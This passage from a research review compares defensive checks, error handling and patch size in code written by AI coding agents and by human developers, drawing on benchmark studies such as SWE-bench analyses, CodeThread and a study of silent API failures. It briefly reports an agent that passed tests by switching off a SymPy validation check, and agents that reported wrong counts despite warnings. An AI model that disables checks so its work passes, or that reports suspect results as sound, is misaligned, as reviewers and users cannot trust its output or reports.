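For the main comparison, Parris matched 955 files from AI-written pull requests with 955 human-written files of the same language and similar size, taking no more than four human files from any one project. The AI files had 415 high-severity findings and the human files had 231, a ratio of 1.80. The AI files had more in all three languages, from 1.42 times as many in TypeScript to 2.27 times as many in Python.

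Exception handling made up much of the difference, with 263 findings in AI code and 185 in human code. Fallbacks were about equally common (33 in AI code and 35 in human code), and human code had more unsupervised background tasks (96 against 80). These counts fit what developers say about swallowed exceptions but don't support Goedecke's complaint about fallbacks. The scanner may have missed some fallbacks, because a fallback such as a second method of grouping wiki pages looks much like any other code.

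An earlier pilot with 300 AI-written and 300 human-written files shows that such counts can be unstable. The overall AI-to-human ratio was only 1.32, and Python, which later had the largest gap, showed almost none. In TypeScript the human code looked worse, but one file accounted for 22 of the human code's 32 high-severity findings.

Parris had also formed the hypothesis about quiet failure before designing the scanner to look for it. Matching programs by language and size does not ensure that they do similar work, and code that uses databases and networks has more exceptions to catch. Parris grants that some flagged code is correct in context. When a language model applied the same checks to three files, it confirmed only 5 of the scanner's 22 failures. Parris takes this as a sign that the language model overlooks hidden failures, but the scanner may have been flagging harmless code.

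Overly broad exception handlers reach real projects in large numbers. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, analyzed 302,600 commits (saved sets of changes) that carried the signature of an AI tool. They compared each file before and after the commit and found 484,366 new issues. Of these, 41,374 (8.5%) were overly broad exception handling, or about one for every seven commits. They did not count the same issues in human commits, so their numbers can't show whether AI tools write overly broad handlers more often than people do.

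When researchers have compared single functions written by people and by models, the human code has handled exceptions worse. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, took about 507,000 human-written functions from GitHub and had three models rewrite each one from its description and opening line. In Java, catching exceptions too broadly was among the four most frequent defects in the human code, with 9,749 cases, but was not among the leading defects of any model. In Python, exception handlers written by people often raised a new exception without recording the one that caused it, which makes the original failure harder to trace.

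The setup explains much of this result. The human functions came from working projects, whereas a model that sees only a short description has fewer failures to handle. The models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, also predate most of the complaints. DeepSeek-Coder's Java code had its own version of the problem, since it often just printed an exception's details to the screen.

Another field study, *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), examined 37,623 pull requests, 33,596 written by five agents and the rest by people, but it did not count defensive checks and provides little evidence about error handling. Its nearest measure is branching, or how often the code chooses between paths, which includes both null checks and ordinary logic such as a discount for regular customers. Claude Code's changes branched the most per line and had the deepest nesting, but its typical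 pull request was also far longer, at 495 changed lines against 52 for people.

Kraishan's study is more useful as a warning against treating "AI code" as one thing. Developers later reverted 6.1% of the merged pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, 11.5% of those from people and 14.5% of those from the agent Devin. Codex wrote about 65% of the agents' pull requests, so an average over all of them mostly describes Codex. Parris took the AI files from the same public collection, AIDev, so the mix of agents in that sample could also affect the ratio of 1.80. The pull requests that Kraishan studied date from July 2025 or earlier, before most of today's agents existed.

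### What the code around a check decides

Counting handlers also doesn't reveal whether they work. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests from five agents and found that error handling was the part of the new code that tests most consistently missed. For some constructs, the tests missed 86.0% of the code in Java and 81.0% in Python. An agent's patch can therefore pass every test with handlers that have never run. Yuan and colleagues traced many catastrophic failures to this kind of code.

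Exercises also omit the code that calls the function. A one-line description of `get_price` doesn't include where the item number comes from, which determines whether the function needs to check it. The researcher who scores the answer lacks this information too. Ren and colleagues tended to count a missing check as a fault, while a reviewer who assumed that callers pass valid item numbers would consider that check unnecessary.

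A function written for unknown callers should arguably include more checks, so counts from isolated exercises may not apply to agents that can read the rest of the project. One remedy is to include in the task the information that settles whether a precaution is needed. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with pairs of tasks that differ in one such fact. Another is to compare an agent's patch with the developer's patch for the same task, since both have to work with the same callers. Developers also add redundant checks, but they usually know what the rest of their program guarantees.

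## Agents' patches compared with developers' patches

Two studies compared agents' patches with developers' patches on SWE-bench Verified and seem to disagree. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that agents write longer patches than developers and that 20–30% of the longer ones are "overly defensive". Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, found that agents' code is on average slightly more necessary than developers' code. Much of the disagreement comes from how each study uses the developer patch.

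### Longer patches and the "overly defensive" label

Wang and colleagues studied patches from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard that resolved their task. They stripped both the agent's patch and the developer's patch of new files (agents often leave behind scripts that reproduce the bug), non-Python files, and changes to tests. They then calculated a "bloat ratio" by dividing the number of characters in the agent's patch by the number in the developer's. A ratio of 1.5 means the agent's patch is 50% longer.

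Agents' patches were consistently longer than developers', and every model exceeded a ratio of 1.5 on more than 15% of the tasks it resolved. Newer models tended to have higher ratios, but the ratio had little to do with how many tasks a model resolved. The newest models Wang and colleagues plot, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from late 2025.

An average of ratios gives small fixes a lot of influence. Suppose a developer fixes one bug with 100 characters and another with 2,000, and an agent fixes the same bugs with 300 and 1,800. Both write 2,100 characters in total, but the agent's ratios are 3.0 and 0.9, which average 1.95.

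Wang and colleagues used two LLM judges, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to assess what the extra code was for. The judges read every resolved patch that was longer than the developer's and chose one or more of five reasons for the extra length.

| Reason | Share of the longer patches |
|---|---|
| Verbose implementation | about 60% |
| Scope creep | 50–65% |
| Overly defensive | 20–30% |
| Excessive documentation | 20–30% |
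| Overengineered | about 10% |

The instructions define "overly defensive" as adding defensive code that the developer patch (the "gold patch") does not include. This covers error handling, type checks, null checks and input validation, as well as overly broad catches, unneeded fallbacks and options that make a library function ignore errors. The label is for code that handles cases "that the gold patch trusts won't occur".

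The same instructions tell the judges to assume that the developer patch is "the minimal, optimal solution", so a judge that follows them can never conclude that the developer forgot a check. Suppose a developer repairs the shop's `get_price` by correcting a misspelled table name. One agent makes the same correction and adds the handler that returns 0. Another makes the correction and validates the item number, because it comes from a web address that a visitor typed. Both patches get the label, although the first agent's handler can make goods free and the second agent's check protects a trust boundary.

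Developer patches are not a very reliable standard. In a blind review run by METR (2026), a research organization, maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of developer patches, all of which had been merged years before.

The 20–30% is also a share of the longer patches, so the share of all resolved patches must be lower. The judges did not count checks that developers included and agents left out, but another part of the study suggests there were some. Wang and colleagues asked the same two judges to compare the patches' behavior, and the judges found that around 20% of resolved patches did not do something the developer's patch did. That category covers every kind of missing behavior, including missing checks. About a third of patches handled edge cases differently from the developer's, in either direction.

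### Asking for smaller patches

Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *Refine After Generation*, counted the lines changed by patches from 28 systems on the leaderboard as of November 2025. Every system changed more lines than the developers did on the tasks it resolved, and the median system changed 121.78% more. The median system's patches also had 43.99% higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through the code. This count, like Kraishan's measure of branching, includes ordinary logic as well as defensive checks.

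Some of the extra lines are tests and leftover scripts. Four systems changed over 1,000% more lines than the developers, and at least 79% of each system's resolved patches contained tests or leftover scripts. But the Trae system, whose patches contained neither, still changed 97.85% more lines than the developers. For agents that write tests, the comparison also overstates the difference, because SWE-bench stores the developers' tests in a separate file and does not count them in the developer patch.

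Asking agents for minimal changes hasn't been enough to bring their patches down to the developers' size. Luo and colleagues grouped systems by what their prompts say about patch size. Systems explicitly told to make minimal changes wrote patches that were on average 208.83% larger than the developers', compared with 191.39% for systems given no guidance on size and 49.65% for those given only implicit guidance. These figures don show that the instruction has no effect, because the systems also differ in their models and tools, and a team might add the instruction precisely because its agent writes too much.

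Asking a model to shorten a finished patch reduces its size far more, but breaks some of the fixes. Luo and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 shorten patches from four systems. OpenHands' patches went from 126.60% larger than the developers' to 7.74% larger, but resolved 330 tasks instead of 359. The other three systems' patches each resolved 30 to 44 fewer tasks after shortening.

Luo and colleagues then trained a smaller model for the job. It cut the average excess from 242.14% to 4.24%, and each system resolved between 4 fewer and 24 more tasks. To create training examples, they had GPT-5.2 pad developers' patches with bad coding habits, such as catching an error in the calling code instead of fixing its cause. The model's training therefore included some examples of removing misplaced handlers. But Luo and colleagues measured size and complexity, so it isn't clear how many defensive checks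 the model removed or whether it removed the right ones.

### Removing a patch one block at a time

A long patch may be long because the task needs it. Goel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, tested this directly by deleting parts of patches to see what broke. They used 7,660 successful runs of GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that works from the command line, with 18 different models. Of these, 6,728 runs were on SWE-bench Verified and 932 on DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks. Their method, Delta Residue Attribution, has four steps:

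1. Replay the agent's recorded edits on the original files, noting which step last changed each line. Discard the run if the result differs from the patch that the agent submitted.
2. Split the patch into blocks of neighboring changed lines that can be undone separately. Two changes with a single unchanged line between them belong to the same block, and a new file is one block. Trace each block to the last step that changed it.
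3. Label that step by its purpose, such as debugging, writing the fix or revising it. Simple rules settle some cases and GPT-6.1 Sol labels the rest.
4. Undo one block, leave the others in place and run the benchmark's tests. If a test fails, the block is needed. If they all pass, it is unneeded code. Restore the block and repeat with the next one.

The score for a patch is its necessity precision, NP. Number the blocks from 1 to *n*, and let *r*ᵢ be 1 if undoing block *i* makes a test fail and 0 if it does not. Then

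NP = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ) / *n*,

which is the share of the blocks that the tests need.

Goel and colleagues illustrate this with a function called `parse_date`, which turns text into a date. It should return `None` when the text is empty, but it raises an exception. An agent submits a patch with four blocks:

| Block | Tests when the block is undone | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the type of the input | pass | 0 |
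| 2. Return `None` for empty text | fail | 1 |
| 3. Rename a variable | pass | 0 |
| 4. Log a message for debugging | pass | 0 |

The score is (0 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 0.25. Only block 2 is needed.

Block 1 is a defensive check with a score of 0, but the tests never pass a number to the function, so the score doesn't show whether the check is redundant. The check is useless if every caller passes text, but it may prevent a real failure if one caller reads dates from a spreadsheet where some cells hold numbers.

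The method can also make the opposite mistake and count an unnecessary check as needed. Suppose the original `get_price` called the wrong database function, and an agent corrected the name and wrapped the line in the handler that returns 0. The changed lines are adjacent, so they form one block. Undoing that block brings back the original bug and the tests fail, so the patch scores a perfect 1 and the handler counts as needed along with the fix. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that mixed blocks can mislead. This limitation is serious for defensive checks because an error handler usually wraps the line that performs the main operation.

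### Agents and developers under three rules

Goel and colleagues graded developers' patches in the same way as agents' patches. For the main comparison they counted only blocks of code, leaving out tests, documentation, settings files and changes to comments or formatting. On SWE-bench Verified, agents had a mean NP of 0.887 and developers 0.864. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers, and four showed no significant difference. The other three, Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, left more. Models that resolve similar numbers of tasks can leave very different amounts of unneeded code. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash both resolved about 81% of tasks, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23.

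On average, then, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded. This average understates how common unneeded code is, because a patch with a single code block scores 1 by definition, and half of the developers' patches and many of the agents' have only one. Across all patches, 3,987 of the agents' roughly 15,190 code blocks (26%) were unneeded, compared with 434 of the developers' 1,317 (33%). In patches with at least two code blocks, developers still scored slightly lower than agents, averaging 0.729 compared with about 0.75.

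Because tests miss some behavior, Goel and colleagues also checked most of the unneeded blocks with small scripts that call the changed code and print the results. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the scripts from the task and the block, without access to the benchmark's tests or the developer's patch. Each script ran on the agent's full patch, on the same patch without the block, and on the developer's version. A stricter rule also counts a block as needed if the developer's version behaves like the agent's full patch. In the `parse_date` example, the developer did not add a type check, so block 1 remains unneeded under this rule. A third rule counts a block as needed if removing it changes the result of any script.

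| A block is needed if undoing it | Agents | Developers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes a test fail | 0.887 | 0.864 | +2.3 points |
| makes a test fail, or removes behavior that the developer's version has | 0.925 | 0.970 | −4.5 points |
| makes a test fail, or changes any behavior that the scripts detect | 0.978 | 0.970 | +0.8 points |

The gap reverses under the second rule, with 12 models behind the developers and none ahead. For patches with at least two code blocks, it widens to 11 points. But this rule gives developers a large advantage. It uses the developer's version as the standard, so any developer's block that changes behavior counts as needed, while an agent's block must also match a choice the developer happened to make. Among the unneeded blocks that Goel and colleagues could check, 84% of the developers' counted as needed after the probes, but only 35% of the agents' did.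 The second rule therefore depends on the same assumption as the "overly defensive" label, that the developer's choices were right.

The third rule applies equally to agents' and developers' patches, but it counts too much code as needed. For example, it would count a separate block that made `get_price` return 0 after a failed query, because the block changes the result.

The first rule is the fairest of the three for comparing agents with developers because it applies the same tests to both and uses neither as the standard. It still doesn't reliably show whether a particular check belongs in the code. The gap is about two points and reverses under a different rule, so the data support, at most, the claim that agents' code is about as necessary as developers'.

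Goel and colleagues have not yet had people judge whether the unneeded blocks should be removed. As a partial substitute, they checked whether each block was in a function that the developer had also changed. Of the blocks they flagged as unneeded, 43% were outside any function the developer had changed. This measure predicted the flagged blocks better than block size did, but it also relies on the developer's patch to show where changes belong.

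### What the unneeded code does

Of the 3,559 unneeded code blocks that Goel and colleagues probed, 89% changed the program's behavior, for example by raising or swallowing an exception on inputs close to those in the tests. The other 408 blocks (11%) made no difference in any script. Goel and colleagues describe these as inert guards and duplicate checks, so they are the closest match to redundant checks. They make up about 3% of all the code blocks that agents wrote. Redundant checks in blocks of their own are therefore uncommon in these patches, although the method can't count those inside needed blocks.

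Code that changes behavior is harder to dismiss than a duplicate null check, which a reviewer can ignore with little harm. A new handler, for example, may determine whether the checkout page receives an error when a query fails. The 89% includes changes to ordinary results, and some of the changes are improvements, so it is not a count of harmful handlers.

Of the probed blocks, 35% produced behavior that the developer's version also had. In these cases an agent and a developer independently chose the same behavior, which the benchmark's tests did not check. Some of these blocks may be defensive checks that the program needs. Another 45% changed the program's behavior in a way that the developer's version did not. These could be unwanted changes or precautions that the developer overlooked, and the comparison doesn't show which.

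An earlier study shows how a patch can remove a needed check without failing any test. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, compared test-passing patches from three agents with the developers' patches and found that 29.6% behaved differently. One task involved SymPy, a mathematics library that rejects points with imaginary coordinates. In one mode, a bug made it reject ordinary points too. The developer corrected the check, but the agent switched it off in that mode, so SymPy would accept imaginary coordinates there. The benchmark's tests still passed because none of them included an invalid point in that mode.

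Unneeded code also gets little testing. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in the agents' code. The benchmark's tests caught 83.4% of the bugs in needed code and 31.2% of those in unneeded code. Some difference is inevitable, since the study defines unneeded code as code that can be removed without making those tests fail. But the agents' own tests also caught only 31.2% of the bugs in unneeded code, compared with 73.2% in needed code. Agents often don't test that the precautions they add work, and the coverage study of agents' pull requests found the same for error handling.

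According to the labels from step 3, agents wrote 83% of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks while writing the fix and another 11% while revising it. They wrote only 154 blocks while debugging. Most of the unneeded code was part of the intended solution, so telling agents to clean up debugging leftovers, such as forgotten temporary checks, would remove very little of it.

### Larger features in DeepSWE

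Most SWE-bench Verified tasks need a small fix. DeepSWE's 113 tasks require whole features in Go, TypeScript, Python, Rust or JavaScript, and agents' patches there have about six times as many blocks. Mean NP was lower on DeepSWE for both groups, at 0.797 for agents and 0.785 for developers, but the agents' average covers only the tasks they solved. When Goel and colleagues compared each model with the developers on the same tasks, the developers were ahead by half a point on average. Two models were significantly worse than the developers and none was significantly better.

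Models that solved more DeepSWE tasks also tended to leave more unneeded code, with a rank correlation of −0.59 between resolve rate and NP. On SWE-bench Verified the correlation was close to zero (−0.10). Stronger models may add more than they need when a task gives them more freedom, or they may handle more situations that the tests don't cover. Goel and colleagues ran their behavioral probes only on SWE-bench Verified, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. The results are also harder to interpret because a feature often comes in a new file, which counts as one block however many redundant checks it contains.

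### Why the two studies disagree

Goel and colleagues also found that agents' patches are larger. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers. The ratio falls to 1.09 without test files and to 0.86 for code blocks alone, meaning the median model changed less code than the developers did. Tests made up 61% of the agents' extra edits (test edits and unneeded blocks), code 21%, documentation 13%, and comments or formatting 5%. On DeepSWE, however, code made up 58% of the extra edits.

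A reviewer might welcome many of the tests that agents added. In the experiment with planted bugs, the added tests caught 68.1% of the bugs, while the existing tests in the same files caught 45.6%. Counting the added tests as bloat would penalize an agent for checking its work.

Wang and colleagues removed tests before calculating the bloat ratio, so tests don't explain why they found longer patches. Comments explain part of it, because they count toward a patch's length in characters but not toward Goel and colleagues' code blocks. Wang and colleagues also averaged the ratios task by task, which gives small fixes more weight than comparing total lines does. Goel and colleagues tested mostly newer models, which may write more concise code. In their data, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 1.15 times as many lines of code as the developers, and its successor Haiku 5.5 changed 0.81 times as many. But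 this comparison covers only one family of models, each measured on the tasks it solved, so it isn't enough to disprove the upward trend that Wang and colleagues saw in 2025.

The two studies differ most in what they count as excess code. Wang and colleagues' judges looked for code that the developer didn't write, and only in patches that were longer than the developer's. Goel and colleagues looked in both the agents' and the developers' patches for code that wasn't needed to pass the tests. When they also used the developer's patch as a standard, their results became unfavorable to the agents.

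The two studies support a narrower claim than the one developers usually make. Agents' patches are larger, but for small fixes most of the additions are tests and documentation. As far as the tests can show, the code itself is about as necessary as developers' code. A smaller part of it is unneeded, and that part often changes what the program does on unusual inputs or after an error. Developers' complaint could therefore still be right about particular handlers. One misplaced catch in a 40-line patch can hide a failed payment while barely affecting the patch's length or NP.

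### Deleting unneeded code afterwards

Goel and colleagues tried three ways of removing unneeded code without access to the benchmark's tests. The simplest was to stop the agent as soon as its own tests first passed. On the patches that agents had gone on editing after that point, this raised mean NP only from 0.700 to 0.710, because the agents had already written most of the unneeded code by then.

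In a self-audit, the model that wrote the patch, or a closely related model, had to justify each block and drop any it could not. In test-based pruning, a program undid one block at a time and left it out if the agent's tests and the project's existing tests still passed. Precision is the share of deleted blocks that were unneeded, and recall is the share of unneeded blocks that the method deleted. Both measures use the stricter test, with the developer patch as reference.

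| Method | Precision | Recall | Patches that still resolve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |
| Test-based pruning | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |

The rows cover different sets of patches. The self-audit covered 6,345 patches, but pruning covered only 2,495, because the others had no agent-written tests that Goel and colleagues could rerun reliably.

The self-audit suggests that models can identify some of the unnecessary code in their own patches. Among blocks that the benchmark's tests did not need, models without access to the developer's patch removed 40.5% of those whose behavior that patch lacked, but only 14.7% of those whose behavior it shared. They still kept nearly two-thirds of the unneeded code, so asking a model to review its patch helps but does not fully solve the problem.

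Pruning finds more of the unneeded code, but more than half of the blocks it deletes are needed. Most of these mistakes involve behavior that neither the agent's tests nor the existing tests cover. Checks on untrusted input are especially likely to be deleted by mistake. If no test sends bad input, every test passes without the check, so the pruning program deletes it.

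## Experiments on harm to correctness and speed

A patch can pass every test and still cause trouble for whoever changes the code next. SWE-bench can't detect this, because each task ends once the tests have run. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a follow-up task to test whether later work goes worse when it builds on code written by an agent. The experiment is the most direct evidence so far that changed defensive checks can damage later work, although the researchers traced only a few failures to a particular change.

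### The same follow-up task on two versions of the code

The method, called CodeThread, splits an ordinary benchmark task in two:

1. Start from the project as it stood before the developers' fix, and delete the contents of the functions that the task concerns, leaving their names and inputs.
2. Have a language model describe what the empty functions should do, and have an agent fill them in. The developers' original code serves as the human version.
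3. Keep the agent's version only if it passes the tests that the original code passed and still fails the tests for the later fix.
4. Give an agent the benchmark's original task twice, once on each version, and compare the resolve rates.

Because of step 3, both versions get the same results on the project's existing tests, and neither has a head start on the follow-up task. An agent always does that task, so any consistent difference in the results should come from the code it starts with.

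Patel and colleagues ran this experiment with four models on four benchmarks. SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro extend the original benchmark to more programming languages and to larger changes, and FeatBench tests whether models can add new features. The table shows the change in resolve rate, in percentage points, when the agent built on an agent's code instead of the developers' code. It covers only tasks where all four models got through step 3.

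| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

The resolve rate fell in 12 of the 16 combinations. The largest drop was GLM 4.7's on SWE-bench Pro, from 45.2% to 32.0%. Some of the other differences are very weak evidence because they come from only one or two tasks. FeatBench had only 16 shared tasks, so GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points there is two tasks, and each difference of 3.1 points on SWE-bench Multilingual is one task. Each agent also made only one attempt per version, and an agent that solves a task once may well fail it the next time.

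The pooled results are more convincing. Across all models and benchmarks, the agent succeeded on one version and failed on the other in 454 cases. It succeeded only on the developers' version in 64.3% of these and only on the agent's version in 35.7%. If it made no difference who wrote the first version, the cases should split about evenly. Chance probably explains many individual cases, but it is unlikely to explain such an uneven split.

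### Changed checks among the failures

To find out what made the agents' code harder to build on, Patel and colleagues had the language model DeepSeek-V4 Pro compare each agent's first version with the developers' and choose one of ten labels for the main difference. Three of the labels concern defensive checks:

- Input gating means that the agent added or removed a check that makes the function stop early on some inputs, for example by raising an exception when the item number is missing.
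- A silent fallback lets the function run, but on substituted or converted data. An agent might write `order.get("country", "US")` where the developers wrote `order["country"]`, which raises an exception if there is no country.
- Error handling covers exceptions that the agent's version raises, catches or passes on differently. A `get_price` that returns 0 after a failed query would get this label if the developers' version let the exception through.

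An agent that drops a necessary null test gets the same label as one that adds a redundant test. Findings based on these labels are therefore about changes to checks in general, not just excess ones.

Patel and colleagues then used logistic regression, a standard way of relating a yes-or-no outcome to several possible influences at once. They had complete data for 405 of the 454 cases. Let *P* be the probability that the agent succeeded only on the developers' version, and let *E* be 1 if the agent's first version had one of the three labels and 0 if it did not. The model has the form

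log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*E* + other terms,

where the other terms stand for code complexity, code length, the places the agent edited, the difficulty of the task, the benchmark and the model. The quantity *P* / (1 − *P*) is the odds. Changing *E* from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds by e^*b*₁, which came out at 1.83, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 2.92.

For example, suppose that without a changed check, the developers' version does better in 60 of 100 cases where the two outcomes differ, which gives odds of 1.5. With a changed check, the odds become 1.5 × 1.83, or about 2.75, so the developers' version does better in about 73 of 100 such cases. The ratio applies only to cases where the outcomes differ, so it does not mean that a changed check makes failure 1.83 times as likely.

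None of the usual measures of the first version's complexity or length, including cyclomatic complexity, predicted which version would win. Their odds ratios ranged from 0.92 to 1.03, and every interval included 1, the value for no effect. A reviewer who relied on these measures would have missed the differences that mattered here. Longer edits in the follow-up task were associated with failure on the agent's version (odds ratio 1.88), but this may be because struggling agents write more code.

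### Three changed checks

One of the printed cases involves the C function `clusterManagerMoveSlot`. The developers' version returns zero if the operation fails, which passes the failure on to the calling code. The agent's version searches the error message for certain keywords and, if it finds them, prints the error and carries on. The agent did not correct this during the follow-up task, and a test failed as a result. The mistake is much like the one in the HBase handler that logged "split failed" and continued.

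In a TypeScript project, the agent repeated an unnecessary restriction from its own earlier code. Its first version gave an on-screen option a `disabled` property that the developers' version did not have, so clicking the option no longer opened a dialog box. During the follow-up task, the agent added a new option with the same property, and all nine follow-up tests failed because the dialog never appeared. Anthropic's instruction to match the surrounding code could spread a bad check in the same way.

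In a Python case, the agent made the opposite mistake and left out a check. The developers' function rejects a call with two lists, while the agent's version accepts them and builds a result. The follow-up work was in a different function, so the check was never added, and the test that expected a rejection failed.

### How much the changed checks explain

The regression explains little of the variation in whether follow-up tasks succeed. Its McFadden R², which measures how much the predictors improve on a model without them, is 0.069, where 0 means no improvement.

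The labels seem fairly reliable. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with the model in 48 cases on whether the difference concerned defensive checks, but had seen the model's label and reasoning first. With labels from a second model, Kimi K2.6, the odds ratio was 1.70 and still statistically significant.

Showing that a changed check caused a particular failure is harder. Patel and colleagues looked at 262 cases in which the agent succeeded only on the developers' version and the two first versions differed in more than style. DeepSeek-V4 Pro judged that the difference had survived the follow-up task unchanged in 85.9% of them, but it could trace a failing test to the difference in only 54 (20.6%). Those 54 include differences of every kind, such as a changed return value, so the number due to defensive checks is probably smaller. They come from about 2,500 comparisons, so the traceable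 damage affects roughly 2% of follow-up tasks or less. That rate is modest for one change, but a large project goes through hundreds of changes, and agents rarely corrected the earlier differences.

The design may exaggerate the effect because the follow-up tests come from the original developers and require the code to behave as theirs did. An agent's version can fail them just because it behaves differently, even if its behavior is reasonable.

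The agents may also have added some of the checks because the instructions called for them. Each description of an empty function has sections on exceptions and edge cases that a language model wrote. The printed example, for a function in the astronomy library Astropy, requires an error if the inputs are incompatible and requires the function to handle a model with no outputs "gracefully". None of the four implementation steps underneath includes either check. An agent that followed the whole description could therefore add checks that the developers never wrote.

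Patel and colleagues did not test how well people can build on agents' code, and the models they used have since had several successors. Goel and colleagues found that most unneeded code in agents' patches changes what the program does, which fits the idea that the harm comes from changed behavior rather than added length. But CodeThread supports the conclusion that an agent can break later work by adding or removing checks without understanding their purpose, which is a narrower claim than the usual complaint.

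### Wrong numbers that look right

CodeThread reveals little about hidden failures, such as the false price from `get_price`, because benchmark tests seldom make an operation fail. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) created such failures on purpose in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*. Their study shows what happens to whoever receives the result, but not how often agents write bad fallbacks, because its agents answered questions and did not write programs.

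An API is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. Dip and colleagues tested 15 public research APIs and found that 11 gave a normal-looking answer to at least one faulty request. For instance, if the request misspelled the name of a filter, the service ignored the filter, counted everything and reported success, which made one count 691 times too large.

In the main experiment, agents had to count how many records in a purpose-built catalogue of 400 matched two or three conditions. The service was then set to return wrong counts without an error message. Seven open models reported a wrong number in 74.0% of these runs.

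A simple check can detect most of the faults. For conditions *A* and *B*, the counts should satisfy

*N*(*A* and *B*) + *N*(*A* and not *B*) = *N*(*A*).

Suppose a shop has 90 red shirts, 60 in stock and 30 out of stock. A working service returns 60 shirts for the in-stock query and 30 for the out-of-stock query, which add up to 90. A service that ignores the stock filter returns 90 for each query, for a total of 180 instead of 90. The harness, the software that runs the agent's requests, can send the extra queries and compare the totals without involving the model.

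Dip and colleagues kept the check the same and varied what happened after it failed. The table gives the percentage of faulty runs that ended in a wrong answer. Sol, Terra and Luna are versions of GPT-5.6.

| Response when the check fails | Seven open models (average) | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0 | 89.4 | 62.3 | 59.0 |
| The harness warns the agent | 70.1 | 11.3 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
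| The harness warns, and the prompt allows "cannot be determined" | 18.2 | 2.3 | 35.9 | 45.1 |
| The harness withholds the number | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

A warning alone barely helped the open models. Of their wrong answers after a warning, 40% mentioned it but still gave the number. A short sentence permitting the answer "cannot be determined" reduced the average share of wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2%, though individual models ranged from 0% to 59%. General advice to be cautious, without the check, left 73.3% of the answers wrong.

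This is good evidence that a check's value depends on what happens after it detects a problem. A program that detects a bad result, logs a warning and returns the result anyway is like the open models in the second row. When the number was withheld, the open models almost never gave a wrong answer to a faulty query, but their correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. A shop that would lose $80 on a false price would accept that tradeoff, but somebody who only needs a rough count might not.

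Dip and colleagues also tested a fallback in which the harness tried to work out the count another way when the check failed. This gave the correct answer in 57.3% of runs with the faults it was designed for. They then wrote six new types of fault and ran 216 tasks without a language model. Withholding suspect numbers led to 53 wrong answers and 41 correct ones, with no answer for the rest. The fallback gave 102 wrong answers and 79 correct ones, and it marked 49 of the wrong repairs as verified. A fallback can be very useful for failures its author foresaw, but it is risky as a general response to errors.

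### Hidden failures in a running system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), a case study of a working personal assistant, shows how long such failures can last. It reports 22 incidents over eight weeks in the assistant, which runs about 40 scheduled jobs and which Wu built and runs with help from Claude. In one incident, an automated tool added a line to eight scripts but left out the import that the line needed, so each script raised an exception. A guard caught the exception and let the script continue, so all eight scripts skipped a new validation step while every test passed.

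In another incident, a weekly review job fell back to a simple text filter when its call to a language model failed. The filter produced leftover headings instead of a review, and the job recorded that the model had written them. The result looked plausible enough that nobody noticed for weeks.

Wu does not say who wrote the guard or the fallback, so the incidents are not evidence that generated code is worse than other code. Wu also studied only failures that had gone unnoticed for a time, which makes them look more typical than they are. People found roughly 70% of them by reading what the assistant sent out, although the system had 4,286 unit tests. Failures could go unnoticed for longer in a program whose output nobody reads, such as a nightly update of a shop's prices.

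### Asking for secure code

Agents have the best reason to add checks when the checks are for security, but even these can do harm by rejecting valid input. Measuring this requires testing both whether the program works and whether attacks succeed. *BaxBench* (2025), an early benchmark of this kind, has models write the server side of web applications, then runs ordinary tests and real attacks against them. Its 392 tasks combine 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks.

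Several studies have since found that more attention to security can make code work less well. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), agents either had to identify the security weaknesses a task might involve before starting or were told the relevant one. Both kinds of guidance slightly increased the number of solutions that were correct and secure, but reduced the number that worked, secure or not. The drop was larger when the agents identified the weaknesses themselves.

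*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) gives the clearest examples of how a misplaced check harms correctness. One task asks for a JavaScript function that stores a user's values in the header of a web response. An attacker who can put a line break in a value can add extra header lines. Given only the task, the model Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote five versions, none of which checked for line breaks. When the prompt also described possible weaknesses, the model blocked the attack but allowed only a single language code in the language header. Most versions therefore rejected `en-US, en; q=0.9`, an ordinary value that lists a visitor's preferred languages in order. A better version rejected only line breaks.

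Another task was to write a Python function that lists the files in a folder. One generated version rejected every absolute path, even though the task gives `/tmp/reports` as a valid example. All five versions in that group passed the security test, but only one worked.

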